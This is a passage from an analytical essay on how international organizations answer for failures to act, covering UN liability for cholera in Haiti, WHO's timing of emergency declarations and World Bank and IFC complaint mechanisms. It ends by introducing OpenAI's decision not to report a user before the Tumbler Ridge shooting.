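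Money probably mattered too. In 1998 the General Assembly capped compensation at $50,000 for each injury, illness or death on a peacekeeping mission, unless the Assembly approves more or the UN's personnel were grossly negligent. At that rate, 10,000 deaths would cost $500 million. The 820,000 illnesses could in theory cost $41 billion, several times the UN's annual peacekeeping budget.

Real awards would have been far lower, because the rules exclude payment for pain and suffering and most cholera patients recover within days. The UN could also have negotiated a lump sum. In 1965 it settled claims by 1,400 Belgians over its operation in the Congo for $1.5 million, paid through the Belgian government. That settlement depended on a government willing to take up its citizens' claims, and the Haitians did not have one.

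### Georges v. United Nations

In October 2013 some of the victims sued the UN in a federal court in New York. They argued that the UN had lost its immunity under the Convention by neglecting its duty, under the same treaty, to settle claims. The United States government told the court that the UN was still immune. Judge J. Paul Oetken dismissed the case in January 2015, and a federal appeals court upheld his decision on 18 August 2016.

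The appeals judges reasoned that the Convention makes only one exception to the UN's immunity, for cases in which the UN has expressly waived it. Nothing in the text makes immunity depend on compliance with section 29. The judges did not decide whether the UN had breached that section or whether it had caused the epidemic. The European Court of Human Rights had reached much the same result three years earlier in a case about Srebrenica.

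The people whom section 29 was meant to protect therefore cannot enforce it, even when the UN offers them nothing at all.

### The apology and the 400 million dollars

In the week of that ruling, Ban's office conceded for the first time that the UN had been involved in the initial outbreak. On 1 December 2016, Ban apologized to the Haitian people in the General Assembly. "We simply did not do enough with regard to the cholera outbreak," he said, adding that the UN was profoundly sorry for its role. Oddly, he apologized mainly for an omission, although the best evidence against the UN concerned what its camp had put into a river. The UN accepted moral responsibility but still denied any legal liability.

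Ban also announced a "new approach" that would cost about $400 million over two years. Roughly half was for treating and preventing cholera and improving water and sanitation, and the other half for the people hit hardest by the disease. The money was to come from voluntary contributions. By February 2017 so little had arrived that Ban's successor, António Guterres, asked governments to tell him by 6 March whether they planned to contribute, according to HaitiLibre (2017).

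Most of them gave little or nothing. The table combines figures from the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026) and its *UN Haiti Cholera Response Multi-Partner Trust Fund 2024 Annual Report* (2025).

| Haiti cholera fund | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Sought in 2016 for the whole plan | 400 million |
| Contributed to the fund by the end of 2025 | 21.9 million |
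| Transferred to UN agencies by the end of 2025, including interest | 22.3 million |
| Spent by those agencies by the end of 2024 | 17.8 million |
| Left in the fund at the end of 2025 | 0.56 |

The fund had raised about 5.5 per cent of the target, and nobody contributed in 2025. The American aid agency USAID gave $10 million, nearly half of the total. Nepal gave $5,237, and Belize, Grenada and Palau gave $79 each. China and Russia are not listed as donors. Donors also paid for cholera work in Haiti outside the fund, so these figures understate the whole effort, but the fund was most directly tied to Ban's promise.

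The UN had considered paying the families of the dead, but chose community projects instead. By the end of 2024 these had reached 43 communities and included water points, latrines, a youth centre and a solar-powered mill. In the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's report, one resident describes being asked for the first time what people there needed, and then seeing action. That is valuable, but a mill serves everyone in a village, whether or not cholera killed their relatives. The agencies' total spending by the end of 2024 was about $1,800 per recorded death in the epidemic.

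Cholera returned in October 2022, after about three and a half years without a confirmed case. Genetic tests suggest that the new strain descended from the one that arrived in 2010. By the end of 2024 Haiti had reported another 88,456 suspected cases and 1,351 deaths.

### What the 2026 draft guidelines would change

Lawyers have long suggested that independent bodies hear claims like these. *First report on the settlement of international disputes* (Reinisch, 2023) recounts that in 1971 the Institute of International Law, an association of scholars, recommended such bodies for people injured when UN forces break the laws of war. Reinisch, an Austrian lawyer, led the International Law Commission's work on the disputes of international organizations. That project began with disputes between organizations and states, but the Commission widened it to include private parties, who bring far more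 of the claims.

Governments had pressed for some protection for claimants. *Third report on the settlement of disputes* (Reinisch, 2025) quotes Guatemala's view that immunity must never set aside access to justice, and a similar warning from Malaysia. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 are intended to preserve both immunity and access to justice.

Fife (2026), in *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties*, explains the text on behalf of the committee that drafted it. States are to respect organizations' immunity, and in return organizations "shall make provision for appropriate modes" of settling disputes with private parties. The committee took that phrase from section 29 but dropped the restriction to contracts and private-law disputes. Dropping this restriction would have helped the Haitians more than any other change, because the UN rejected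 their claims by classifying them as something other than private-law disputes.

Under another guideline, claimants should have wider access to courts or to reasonable alternatives, which must be effective and must not amount to arbitrariness or a denial of justice. The UN's 2013 letter does not appear to meet that standard. A local board of UN staff might meet it for a claim over a damaged fence, but probably not for claims arising from an epidemic.

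The Commission did less about the imbalance between the parties. *Statement by Mr. Mario Oyarzábal* (Oyarzábal, 2026) had criticized an earlier draft for leaving the choice of procedure open, which favours the stronger side. Oyarzábal pointed out that people harmed by peacekeepers can rarely afford arbitration, and that organizations sometimes appoint the members of their own claims boards. The committee then added that the parties should take account of any disparity between them, but it did not prescribe a procedure. Fife says that even an ombudsperson could count as a reasonable alternative.

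The guidelines would change little for the existing claimants. These are recommendations, and the duty to provide a procedure does not guarantee that the procedure will resolve any dispute. They do not require the UN to waive its immunity, so a court in New York would probably dismiss the same lawsuit again. Future claimants could at least argue that the UN was ignoring a standard its own legal experts drew up.

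The text is not yet final. The International Law Commission issued its 2026 report on 14 September, and governments began debating it in the General Assembly's legal committee on 26 October, according to the UN Sixth Committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026). Serpa Soares thinks any real solution for mass claims would have to involve member states through the General Assembly. Those states would also have to pay for it. So far, they have left the cholera fund with 56 cents.

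## The World Health Organization, accused of acting too soon and too late

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, is responsible for warning the world about dangerous epidemics. Critics accused it of raising a needless alarm over swine flu in 2009, of raising the alarm months late over Ebola in 2014, and of raising it about a week late over Covid-19 in 2020. The WHO's head made the same kind of decision under the same rules each time, so these outbreaks allow an unusually direct comparison between acting wrongly and wrongly failing to act.

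### How WHO declares an emergency

WHO decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". The International Health Regulations of 2005, which bind 196 states, define this as an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. A government must notify WHO of a possible emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. To decide whether an event qualifies, officials ask how serious and how unusual it is, and how likely it is to spread abroad or lead to restrictions on travel and trade.

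WHO's elected head, the Director-General, decides whether to declare an emergency after consulting the affected government and an Emergency Committee of outside experts. The committee only advises, and the government cannot veto a declaration. Mathur and Agarwal, in *Guardian of global health*, a study of WHO's legal responsibility, note that the Director-General can also use reports from journalists, researchers and charities. But WHO must ask the government concerned to verify such reports, and it cannot inspect a country without permission or force a government to share information.

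After a declaration, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, for example on screening travellers, but governments are free to ignore them. The declaration matters mostly because it gets the attention of ministers and donors. It can also harm the affected country, because other countries may close their borders to it. People can therefore suffer from a needless declaration as well as from a late one.

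| Outbreak | First report to WHO | Declaration | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu | 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 7 |
| Ebola in West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 |
| Covid-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 |

### Swine flu, 2009

In April 2009 a new influenza virus, H1N1, spread from Mexico and the United States to several other countries within days. Margaret Chan, then WHO's Director-General, declared an emergency on 25 April. On 11 June she separately declared a pandemic by moving to Phase 6, the highest level of WHO's influenza alert scale. Phase 6 depended on how widely the virus had spread, regardless of its severity, and its announcement triggered some governments' contracts to buy vaccine. The great majority of patients never needed hospital treatment. Chan declared the pandemic over on 10 August 2010.

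By then WHO was facing criticism in the Council of Europe, whose Parliamentary Assembly consists of members of national parliaments. Paul Flynn, a British politician who had written a report for the Assembly, argued that the June declaration had let drug companies profit, according to AFP's *Council of Europe calls for WHO flu handling probe* (2010). In the resolution that followed, *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), the Assembly complained of wasted public money and unjustified fear. It cited "overwhelming evidence" that WHO had vastly overestimated the danger, and objected that WHO was keeping the names and interests of its Emergency Committee members secret.

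The resolution asked WHO to ensure that someone took responsibility for any errors, but the Assembly had no authority over WHO and could only urge governments to use their influence within it. The Assembly also regretted that WHO had not quickly revised its assessment as evidence came in that the disease was mild. This was a complaint about inaction, although the main charge was that WHO had acted too soon.

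At Chan's suggestion, WHO convened a committee of outside experts, chaired by the American health expert Harvey Fineberg, to conduct the official review. The members heard testimony in public, including from Flynn, and had free access to WHO's internal documents. Their report, *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (WHO, 2011), found no evidence of malfeasance or of commercial influence on any decision. It also found that Chan had waited to declare Phase 6 until the virus was undeniably spreading through communities in several regions, rather than rushing the decision.

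Fineberg's committee argued that critics could fairly judge WHO only on what people knew at the time, and the early evidence was alarming. Of 899 patients studied in Mexican hospitals that spring, 58 became critically ill, and 41 per cent of those 58 died. As late as August, advisers to the American president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 deaths in the United States, which turned out to be about five times too high. Governments that wanted vaccine had to order it before they could know the estimate was too high.

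This is a good defence of the decision in June 2009, but a weaker one of WHO's slowness to revise its assessment later, when the evidence was better. The review also found that WHO was to blame for some of the suspicion. Five members of the Emergency Committee and one adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest. WHO judged none serious enough to exclude anyone, but it published the details only after the pandemic was over. It had also consulted only part of the committee before moving from Phase 4 to Phase 5, and had changed descriptions of a pandemic on its website without explanation. The critics were largely right about WHO's secrecy, but they did not show that raising the alarm was unreasonable.

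### Ebola, 2014

The West African Ebola epidemic began in Guinea in 2013, and WHO learned of it the following March. In April WHO told journalists that the outbreak was unprecedented, but it did not mobilize an international response. That month its field staff in Guinea and an Ebola specialist in its African office separately emailed headquarters in Geneva. According to Mathur and Agarwal, the emails included the words "WE NEED SUPPORT". Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity treating patients there, also warned repeatedly that the epidemic was serious. Chan declared an emergency only on 8 August. Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (2015) reported more than 26,000 cases and more than 11,000 deaths by the following May.

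The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), an outside review requested by WHO's Executive Board, found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in declaring the emergency and wrote that WHO had failed to make independent and courageous decisions in the early months. Ashish Jha of Harvard, who worked on a second independent review, called the delay the "most egregious failure", according to The Week's *Ebola crisis*. Fineberg's committee had been much less harsh about the decisions of 2009.

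The assessment panel found many reasons for the delay. Some affected governments at first denied cases or played down the epidemic, partly because they feared for their economies. Case counts were unreliable, and earlier Ebola outbreaks had been small and contained. Warnings from WHO staff either did not reach senior leaders or did not convince them, and the organization did not encourage staff to challenge their superiors. Senior officials seem to have hoped diplomacy would be enough. They were reluctant to confront governments and remembered the criticism over swine flu.

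The worry about trade was well founded. More than 40 countries restricted travel or trade beyond what WHO recommended, which made it harder to get staff and supplies to patients. Still, the panel was probably right to call the delay unjustifiable. Chan could have asked an Emergency Committee for advice without declaring an emergency, but she did not convene one until 6 August.

An earlier declaration, in May or June, would probably have saved lives, because the epidemic became easier to control once governments understood the risk and sent resources. But nobody can say with much confidence how many. Some families hid sick relatives, and unsafe burials spread the virus. An announcement in Geneva would not have stopped either. WHO also had no core budget for emergencies.

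### Whether the swine flu criticism delayed the Ebola declaration

Some people conclude that the attacks on WHO over swine flu in 2009 made it too cautious about Ebola in 2014. The best evidence is that the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, which interviewed senior WHO staff, listed the earlier criticism among the causes of the delay. Chan was Director-General both times, and the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Fourth IHR Review Committee* (2011) records that she personally answered the draft findings on swine flu in March 2011. In the penalty calculation described earlier, she had recently been penalized for raising an alarm but not for staying silent.

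But the panel did not rank its reasons for the delay, and the others might well have caused it even if no one had remembered 2009. Health officials had spent a decade planning for an influenza pandemic, whereas they expected Ebola outbreaks to end quickly in remote villages. This alone could explain much of why WHO took 7 days to declare an emergency over influenza and 138 over Ebola. The Council of Europe had also attacked WHO mostly over secrecy, drug companies and the pandemic declaration in June 2009, and much less over the emergency declaration in April.

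Another reason for doubt is that Chan declared an international emergency over polio in May 2014, while Ebola was spreading. She was evidently still willing to make such declarations, although this one was less likely to embarrass her because governments had already committed to eradicating polio.

If criticism strongly affects how cautious WHO is, the attacks over its delay on Ebola in 2014 should have made it quicker afterwards. It declared an emergency over Zika fairly promptly, in February 2016. But when Ebola broke out in eastern Congo in August 2018, WHO did not declare an emergency until July 2019, after its Emergency Committee had advised against it three times. WHO was already running a large operation in Congo, so this delay probably did less harm than the one in 2014. The criticism over swine flu probably contributed to the 2014 delay, but the evidence does not show that it was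 the main cause.

### Covid-19, 2020

WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on 13 January, and by 21 January there was evidence that the virus was spreading between people in Wuhan. The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January and was divided. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who had succeeded Chan, decided not to declare an emergency yet. He declared one on 30 January.

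In 2020 WHO's members asked for an independent review. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, led the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reported in May 2021. According to Mathur and Agarwal, the panel's main judgements were that the pandemic could have been prevented and that the declaration should have come a week earlier.

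The panel put much of the blame on the regulations and on governments. It thought the regulations held WHO back because they made it rely on governments to confirm information and gave it no right to investigate on site. The panel wanted WHO to be able to publish news of dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice.

It also found that most countries did little in February 2020, after the declaration, and waited to see what would happen. Many acted only after 11 March, when Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic, a word that then had no legal effect under the regulations. Governments that ignored the alarm on 30 January would probably have ignored one on 23 January. The lost week was a real error, but it did much less harm than the delay over Ebola.

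### What the reviews changed

In 2011 Fineberg's committee recommended an emergency fund of at least $100 million and a reserve of health workers. WHO's members did not agree to create the fund until May 2015, after Ebola had killed thousands of people. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel thought the epidemic might have looked very different if governments had backed the regulations with political will and money in the years before it. In 2016 WHO combined emergency work that it had divided between departments into a single programme with its own staff and budget.

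The Ebola panel also wanted an intermediate level of alert, so that the Director-General could issue a warning without declaring a full emergency. WHO replied that a review committee would discuss this. But when governments amended the regulations in 2024, they added a level above the existing one. Since the amendments took effect in September 2025, the Director-General has been able to declare a "pandemic emergency" for the most serious events. This may prevent a repeat of the confusion of March 2020, but it does not help a Director-General who hesitates to issue the first alert.

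In May 2025 WHO's members adopted a separate pandemic agreement, which covers prevention, research and access to vaccines. It is not yet in force because states must first agree on an annex about sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that come from them. WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026) reports that they were still negotiating the annex in September 2026. The following month the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemics by 153 votes, with the United States, Israel and Argentina against, according to Arete News' *U.N. adopts pandemic declaration as global health divisions deepen* (2026).

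None of this created a duty to act that anyone can enforce against WHO. The fund and the emergencies programme gave WHO more capacity, so a lack of means is now a less convincing excuse. The amended regulations also set up a committee to help states carry them out, but it cannot punish anyone and does not review the Director-General's decisions. The pandemic agreement mostly places duties on governments, and it expressly denies WHO any power to order lockdowns or vaccine mandates.

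### The legal case against WHO

The regulations already contained a duty of sorts, since under Article 12 the Director-General "shall determine" whether an event is an emergency. Because this task is set out in writing, a claimant would not need Klabbers's idea of role responsibility. Attribution is also simpler than in Rwanda or Srebrenica, because the regulations give the decision to one official whose conduct counts as WHO's own.

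Mathur and Agarwal argue on this basis that WHO breached its obligations over both Ebola and Covid-19. In their view, the regulations let WHO use unofficial sources so that a government's silence does not excuse WHO's inaction. They treat the decision of 23 January 2020 as a wrongful omission.

The argument is much stronger for Ebola. In January 2020 Tedros convened the committee, considered the evidence and reached a conclusion, as Article 12 requires. The conclusion may have been wrong, but the regulations leave a lot to judgment, and his own experts disagreed. In 2014 Chan did not put the question to a committee for more than four months, despite repeated warnings. A judge could fault that delay without deciding exactly when the epidemic became an emergency.

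Mathur and Agarwal also argue that the regulations' commitment to human rights and to protecting everyone from disease is a peremptory norm, like the ban on genocide. This goes too far, because the peremptory norms that the International Law Commission has identified are mainly prohibitions, such as those on slavery and torture, which are very different from a duty to declare an emergency by a certain date. The claim is also unnecessary to the case if Article 12 creates an ordinary legal duty.

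WHO's defenders reply, with good reason, that it has few powers and depends on its members. Fineberg's committee called the lack of enforceable sanctions the regulations' most important structural shortcoming. By late 2014 only 64 states said they had built the disease surveillance and response systems that the regulations required, and 48 had not reported on their progress. Less than a quarter of WHO's budget came from compulsory membership fees, and donors restricted most of the rest to purposes they chose.

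But WHO's lack of power does not excuse the 138 days it took to declare the Ebola epidemic an emergency. Declaring an emergency takes little money and does not require the affected government's consent, and Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) points out that WHO failed to use authority it already had during the epidemic. Lack of power is a good defence for the weak surveillance in West Africa, the travel bans and the gaps in what China told WHO in early January 2020.

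Even a good claim would face immunity, as the claims over Srebrenica and Haiti did. Mathur and Agarwal suggest asking the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on WHO's duties in an epidemic. In 1996 the court refused to answer WHO's question about the legality of nuclear weapons because the subject lay outside the agency's work, but that reason would hardly apply to epidemics. Charities could urge governments to support the request. The opinion would not be binding, but it could settle whether a late declaration can breach the law. But a majority of member states would have to request the opinion, and many of them broke the same regulations.

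### Withdrawal as a sanction

A dissatisfied member state can also leave WHO. President Donald Trump started the American withdrawal on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, and his government announced its completion a year later. *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), a statement from the American health department (HHS), says the country left because WHO mishandled Covid-19, failed to reform and was not independent of its members' political influence. WHO rejected the accusations and said that the withdrawal made both the United States and the world less safe.

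When the United States joined WHO in 1948, it reserved the right to leave if it gave a year's notice and paid in full what it owed for the current financial year. It gave the notice but had not paid its dues for 2024 or 2025, a debt of about $260 million, according to RNZ (2026). WHO did not approve the withdrawal and referred the matter to its governing bodies.

林 (2026), in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*, reports that WHO cut its budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21 per cent, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, as countries besides the United States also reduced their contributions. Internal documents obtained by Reuters showed that 2,371 of WHO's 9,401 staff left within about six months in 2025. *Trump cuts WHO off from Gavi vaccine alliance funding* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the American government released $600 million for the vaccine alliance Gavi but cut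 WHO off from the funding.

No court or review has imposed a penalty comparable to the United States' withdrawal on an international organization for failing to act. Yet the withdrawal fits Grant and Keohane's definition of accountability badly, because the United States set the standard, judged the case and chose the penalty by itself. The penalty was also not in proportion to any finding. The 2021 panel faulted WHO for a week's delay and wanted governments to give it more money and authority.

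The cuts also fall mainly on people who had no part in the decisions of January 2020, including patients in poor countries and junior staff. They weaken WHO's ability to detect the next outbreak, which makes another late alarm more likely. Threatening to leave might put useful pressure on an organization, but a government that does leave loses most of its influence over reform. The United States rejected the amended regulations in July 2025, while complaining that WHO had failed to reform.

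Other members may gain influence now that the United States has left. China is now the largest contributor of compulsory fees, although its voluntary donations stayed low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). In May 2025 China promised an extra $500 million over five years, but 17 months later there was no record of specific payments, 林 reports. China has also put forward Song Li to succeed Tedros as Director-General. WHO's members are due to choose in 2027, and the United States has given up its vote.

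## The World Bank Inspection Panel and complaints about the Bank's omissions

The World Bank, which lends to governments for roads, dams and other development projects, created the Inspection Panel in 1993 to take complaints from people harmed by the Bank. WHO has no such office for people harmed by a late alarm. The Panel's three members investigate whether the Bank harmed people by breaking its own policies. They report to the Bank's Board of Executive Directors, who represent the member states, and not to management.

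The Panel grew out of protests against dams on the Narmada River in India. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) calls it a political concession that communities forced from the Bank, and says management and several member states never fully accepted it. Another cause was the 1992 Wapenhans report, a review of the Bank's loans that found an "approval culture" in which getting a loan approved mattered more than managing it afterward.

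The Panel's rules explicitly cover inaction. Under the current resolution, adopted in March 2025, complainants must show that "an action or omission of the Bank" affected them because the Bank did not follow its policies (World Bank, 2025). This includes the Bank's failure to follow up on what a borrower promised in a loan agreement. The Panel cannot hear a complaint that is only about the borrower. The clause on follow-up matters because governments and their contractors build the projects, and the Bank's own fault is often failing to check on them.

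By May 2026 the Panel had received 186 complaints, according to Inter Press Service's *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026). Only a minority have led to a full investigation. In the 2025 financial year, the Panel processed eight new requests and registered six, according to its *News & Visuals* page.

### How a complaint proceeds

1. Two or more people in the borrowing country file a request. They must claim that a serious breach of policy has harmed them or probably will, and that they have already complained to management without an adequate response. For newer projects the deadline is 15 months after the loan closes.
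2. Management replies within 21 business days. It can argue that it complied, admit failures of its own, blame the borrower or other outside factors, or accept part of the blame.
3. The Panel has another 21 business days to decide whether the request is eligible and whether to recommend an investigation.
4. The Board authorizes any investigation the Panel recommends. It may discuss technical points such as the deadline, but not the merits.
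5. The complainants and the government can choose mediation, which may last up to 18 months. If they reach an agreement the case closes, and nobody rules on whether the Bank broke its policies.
6. Otherwise the Panel investigates. It has access to the Bank's staff and records, but needs the government's consent to visit the country.
7. Management has six weeks to respond to the findings with an action plan, which the Board must approve.

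The test of harm is narrow. The Panel compares the complainants' situation with what their situation would have been without the project, and disregards "unfulfilled expectations". Suppose a family would have earned $100 a month without an irrigation scheme and expected to earn $150 with it. If the scheme fails and the family still earns $100, the Panel finds no harm. If the family's income falls to $80, the harm is $20 a month, although the family earns $70 less than it expected.

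The Panel must also find that the Bank's failure caused the harm at least in part. Because the Panel awards no money, it does not have to estimate the odds that proper supervision would have prevented the harm. The Dutch judges made that kind of estimate for the men at Srebrenica.

The Panel has little influence over what happens after its report. The *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026) notes that the Panel cannot recommend remedies, although the equivalent bodies at other development banks can. The draft comes from a Task Force that the Bank's governing boards commissioned to study a merger of the Bank's complaints bodies. Management monitors its own action plan unless the Board asks the Panel or the internal auditors to verify it. Before the Board considers the Panel's report, complainants can read the full text only at a Bank office, over two working days, after signing a confidentiality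 agreement. They may not copy any of it.

### The road in western Uganda

In December 2011 the Bank's Board approved $75 million of additional financing for a Ugandan transport project to which the Bank had already lent $190 million. The new money was mainly for upgrading the 66-kilometre road from Kamwenge to Fort Portal. Staff planning the work identified one main social risk, the resettlement of about 2,200 people. The World Bank's *Lessons Learned and Agenda for Action* (2016), a report by management on its own mistakes, found that the project paper mentioned no wider risk from bringing construction workers into a poor rural area. Staff had first proposed Category A, the Bank's highest environmental and social risk category. They later moved the project to Category B, and the records of the main planning meetings do not explain why.

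Residents of the town of Bigodi complained to the Panel on 19 December 2014. The Panel did not register the complaint, because management had not yet heard about the problems and the rules gave it a chance to deal with them first. Three residents, dissatisfied with what the Bank had done, complained again on 11 September 2015, and the Panel registered this request. According to the Inspection Panel's *Transport Sector Development Project*, they alleged that road workers had had sex with minors and made teenage girls pregnant, and that there had been child labour, sexual harassment and inadequate compensation for land.

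The Bank suspended its financing in October and cancelled it in December, before the Panel had begun its investigation. When it announced the cancellation, the World Bank (2015) admitted to inadequate supervision and a "lack of follow-through after serious issues were identified". In the report it submitted on 4 August 2016, the Panel found that repeated breaches of policy had contributed to harm, some of it extremely grave. Management agreed, and conceded that it had consulted residents too little and had assigned staff without the right experience, which had made it slow to see how bad things were and to act.

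The Board approved an action plan on 22 November 2016. According to Bank Information Center's *World Bank Board Approves Action Plan for Uganda Transport Sector Development Project*, the commitments included helping survivors get health care and legal redress, strengthening local governments' response to gender-based violence, and reviewing safeguards in the Bank's other Ugandan projects. The Bank also set up a global task force on gender-based violence and drafted guidance on the arrival of large workforces.

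The first complaint matters most for judging the Bank's inaction. The danger was known from December 2014, and the Bank could suspend payments, yet it took ten months to do so. The rule that management must hear of a problem first probably caused part of that delay for the girls of Bigodi, though it also left a dated record of when the Bank knew. Cancelling the loan was a strong response, but it gave up much of the Bank's leverage over the government and its contractor.

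### What written policies solve and what they leave out

Complainants in the earlier cases struggled to show that an organization had a duty to act. People who go to the Panel can rely on the Bank's own policies, which require it to assess risks, consult residents and supervise borrowers, so they do not need a treaty or Klabbers's argument that a mandate creates duties. The Panel only has to compare what staff did with what the policies required. Because the Bank chose these policies itself, it can hardly call them an illegitimate standard.

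The drawback is that the duty covers only what the policies require. If children in a village die because the Bank never financed a clinic, the villagers have no project to complain about, however good the case for the clinic was. The Panel therefore reviews omissions within projects that the Bank has taken on, but not the Bank's decision not to take on a project.

Policies may also fail to anticipate a harm. In Uganda, the general duty to assess social impacts was broad enough to cover the effects of the workforce, even though nobody had planned for them. But the resolution excludes guidance notes from the policies the Panel can apply. After the scandal, the Bank drafted its guidance on large workforces as a guidance note, so a later team could ignore it without breaking a reviewable policy, unless a binding rule covered the same ground.

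The Panel also cannot award compensation. An action plan may include payments or services, but complainants cannot insist on either, and those who want damages have to find a court that will hear them.

### Jam v. International Finance Corporation

In 2015, some Indian fishermen and farmers sued the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, in Washington. The IFC had agreed in 2008 to lend $450 million for a coal-fired power station at Mundra in Gujarat. The plaintiffs said the plant had damaged their water, air and fishing grounds. The IFC's own complaints body, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), had criticized how the IFC supervised the project. However, courts in Washington had long treated international organizations as almost completely immune.

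On 27 February 2019, the US Supreme Court ruled seven to one for the residents in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*. A 1945 US statute gives international organizations the "same immunity" as foreign governments. The court held that this means the immunity governments have today, which does not cover their commercial activities, so the IFC could face some lawsuits in American courts. The decision does less to help people with claims against the UN, because a separate treaty, the 1946 Convention, protects the UN.

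The residents still lost, because the exception for commercial activity requires a close enough connection with the United States. A district judge dismissed the case in 2020 on the ground that the conduct at its centre had taken place in India. An appeals court agreed in 2021, and in April 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again. The lower courts' reasoning is hard to apply to omissions. The plant was in India, but the residents complained that the IFC had failed to supervise its client, and one could equally say that this failure happened at the IFC's headquarters in Washington.

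The case made complaints bodies more important to the organizations that run them. The Task Force writes that such bodies help support the World Bank Group's legal immunities, presumably because immunity is easier to defend if people can take their complaints somewhere other than a court. However, these bodies are a poor substitute for a court because they cannot order payment.

### Remedy at the IFC

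The CAO has wider powers than the Panel. It can start an investigation without a complaint, which the Bank Information Center's *Key Standards to Preserve Under an Integration* describes as vital where people are afraid to speak up. It also makes recommendations and monitors whether the IFC carries out its action plans. The CAO had 46 open cases in the 2026 financial year, compared with the Panel's ten.

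In September 2020 the CAO used its power to open an investigation on its own initiative, over child sexual abuse at schools in Kenya run by Bridge International Academies, a company in which the IFC had invested. In 2023 the news site The Intercept alleged that IFC management had interfered with the inquiry. A law firm's review then found no "intent to obstruct or frustrate" the CAO, but thought the IFC could have cooperated faster and more rigorously, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' article *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance* (2026).

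By the time the investigation ended, the IFC had sold its stake and had little influence over the company. It still agreed, under an action plan published in 2024, to pay for counselling and health services for survivors. Campaigners objected that the plan did not include individual compensation. The plan nevertheless set an important precedent, because if investors could end their responsibility by selling, they would have a reason to sell as soon as trouble started.

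The IFC has since adopted an approach to "responsible exit". In 2025, it and the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, which insures investments, published an interim approach to remedial action. The IFC is now piloting it. The Task Force expects these steps to reduce disputes over what the IFC owes after it leaves a project, but not to end them.

A case from Cambodia has since cast doubt on how much accountability the IFC's member states will accept. In 2022 borrowers there complained of predatory lending by six microfinance institutions that the IFC had backed. The CAO concluded that the IFC had broken its sustainability policy when it vetted and supervised the lenders, and that borrowers had suffered as a result. Management replied that the policy did not apply to consumer protection in microfinance. In June 2026 the Board agreed with management. The IFC (2026) announced that there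 had been "no policy noncompliance", but that it would help the 18 complainants, for example by having a facilitator arrange easier loan terms.

The head of the CAO resigned the next day. In July the Board ordered the CAO to suspend its other cases on the subject and accept no new ones until the directors had discussed the policy (CAO, 2026). The 18 borrowers may get a fairly good outcome, but the precedent is bad because the directors settled the meaning of the policy after an investigator had found a breach of it. Management's reading may be correct, but an independent body should have decided that. The Panel has the same weakness, since its resolution gives the Executive Directors authority to interpret it.

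Also in June 2026, the World Bank Group's boards approved a merger of the Panel, the Bank's mediation service and the CAO. The World Bank (2026) promised that the new body would be independent of management and that the merger would follow a principle of "non-regression". The boards approved the merger before the new body's policies were written, so complainants do not yet know whether it will keep the CAO's wider powers or the Panel's limits.

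### Whether review makes staff too cautious

Critics worry that such review discourages staff from taking on risky but useful projects. In theory they have a point. A manager whose dam displaces people may face an investigation, while one who never proposes a dam faces none. Applied here, the penalty calculation used earlier for preventive war would set R, the penalty for wrongly refusing to act, at zero. Staff might then prefer safe projects in easy places, leaving poor regions without roads and electricity.

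Evidence on whether the Panel discourages staff from proposing projects is hard to collect, because projects that are never proposed leave no records. The available evidence does not suggest a large effect. Eight new requests in a year is few for a bank that lends worldwide, and the Task Force found that the Panel handles relatively few cases for the size of the Bank's portfolio. The consequences of a complaint also fall mostly on the Bank, which has to carry out an action plan, rather than on individual employees.

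Seventeen years after the Panel's creation, a planning meeting for the road in Uganda dealt mostly with procurement and corruption, and staff regarded the project as a standard road investment. Fear of the Panel evidently had not made them very careful. But cases like this are a biased sample, since the Panel mostly sees projects whose staff were not careful enough.

The Bank and its member states do seem to find complaints burdensome. TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026), by two advocates for affected communities, describes a hydroelectric project in Bhutan that both the Bank and the IFC are financing. The Board approved it on terms that let residents complain only to the Panel, not to the CAO. The advocates think the Bank increasingly regards accountability to such communities as inefficient. That supports the critics' premise that review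 is a burden, although here the Board responded by restricting complaints and going ahead with the dam.

The Panel's standard should also limit excessive caution, because the Panel examines whether staff followed the policies, not whether the project succeeded. A team that assessed the risks, consulted residents and supervised the contractor has a complete defence even if the project goes badly. Excessive paperwork is a more likely problem, as staff document every step in case someone complains, and it may also deter some borrowers.

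## OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

A private company can also learn of a danger and not report it. In June 2025 OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, considered reporting a user to the police, decided against it and banned her account. Eight months later she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia.

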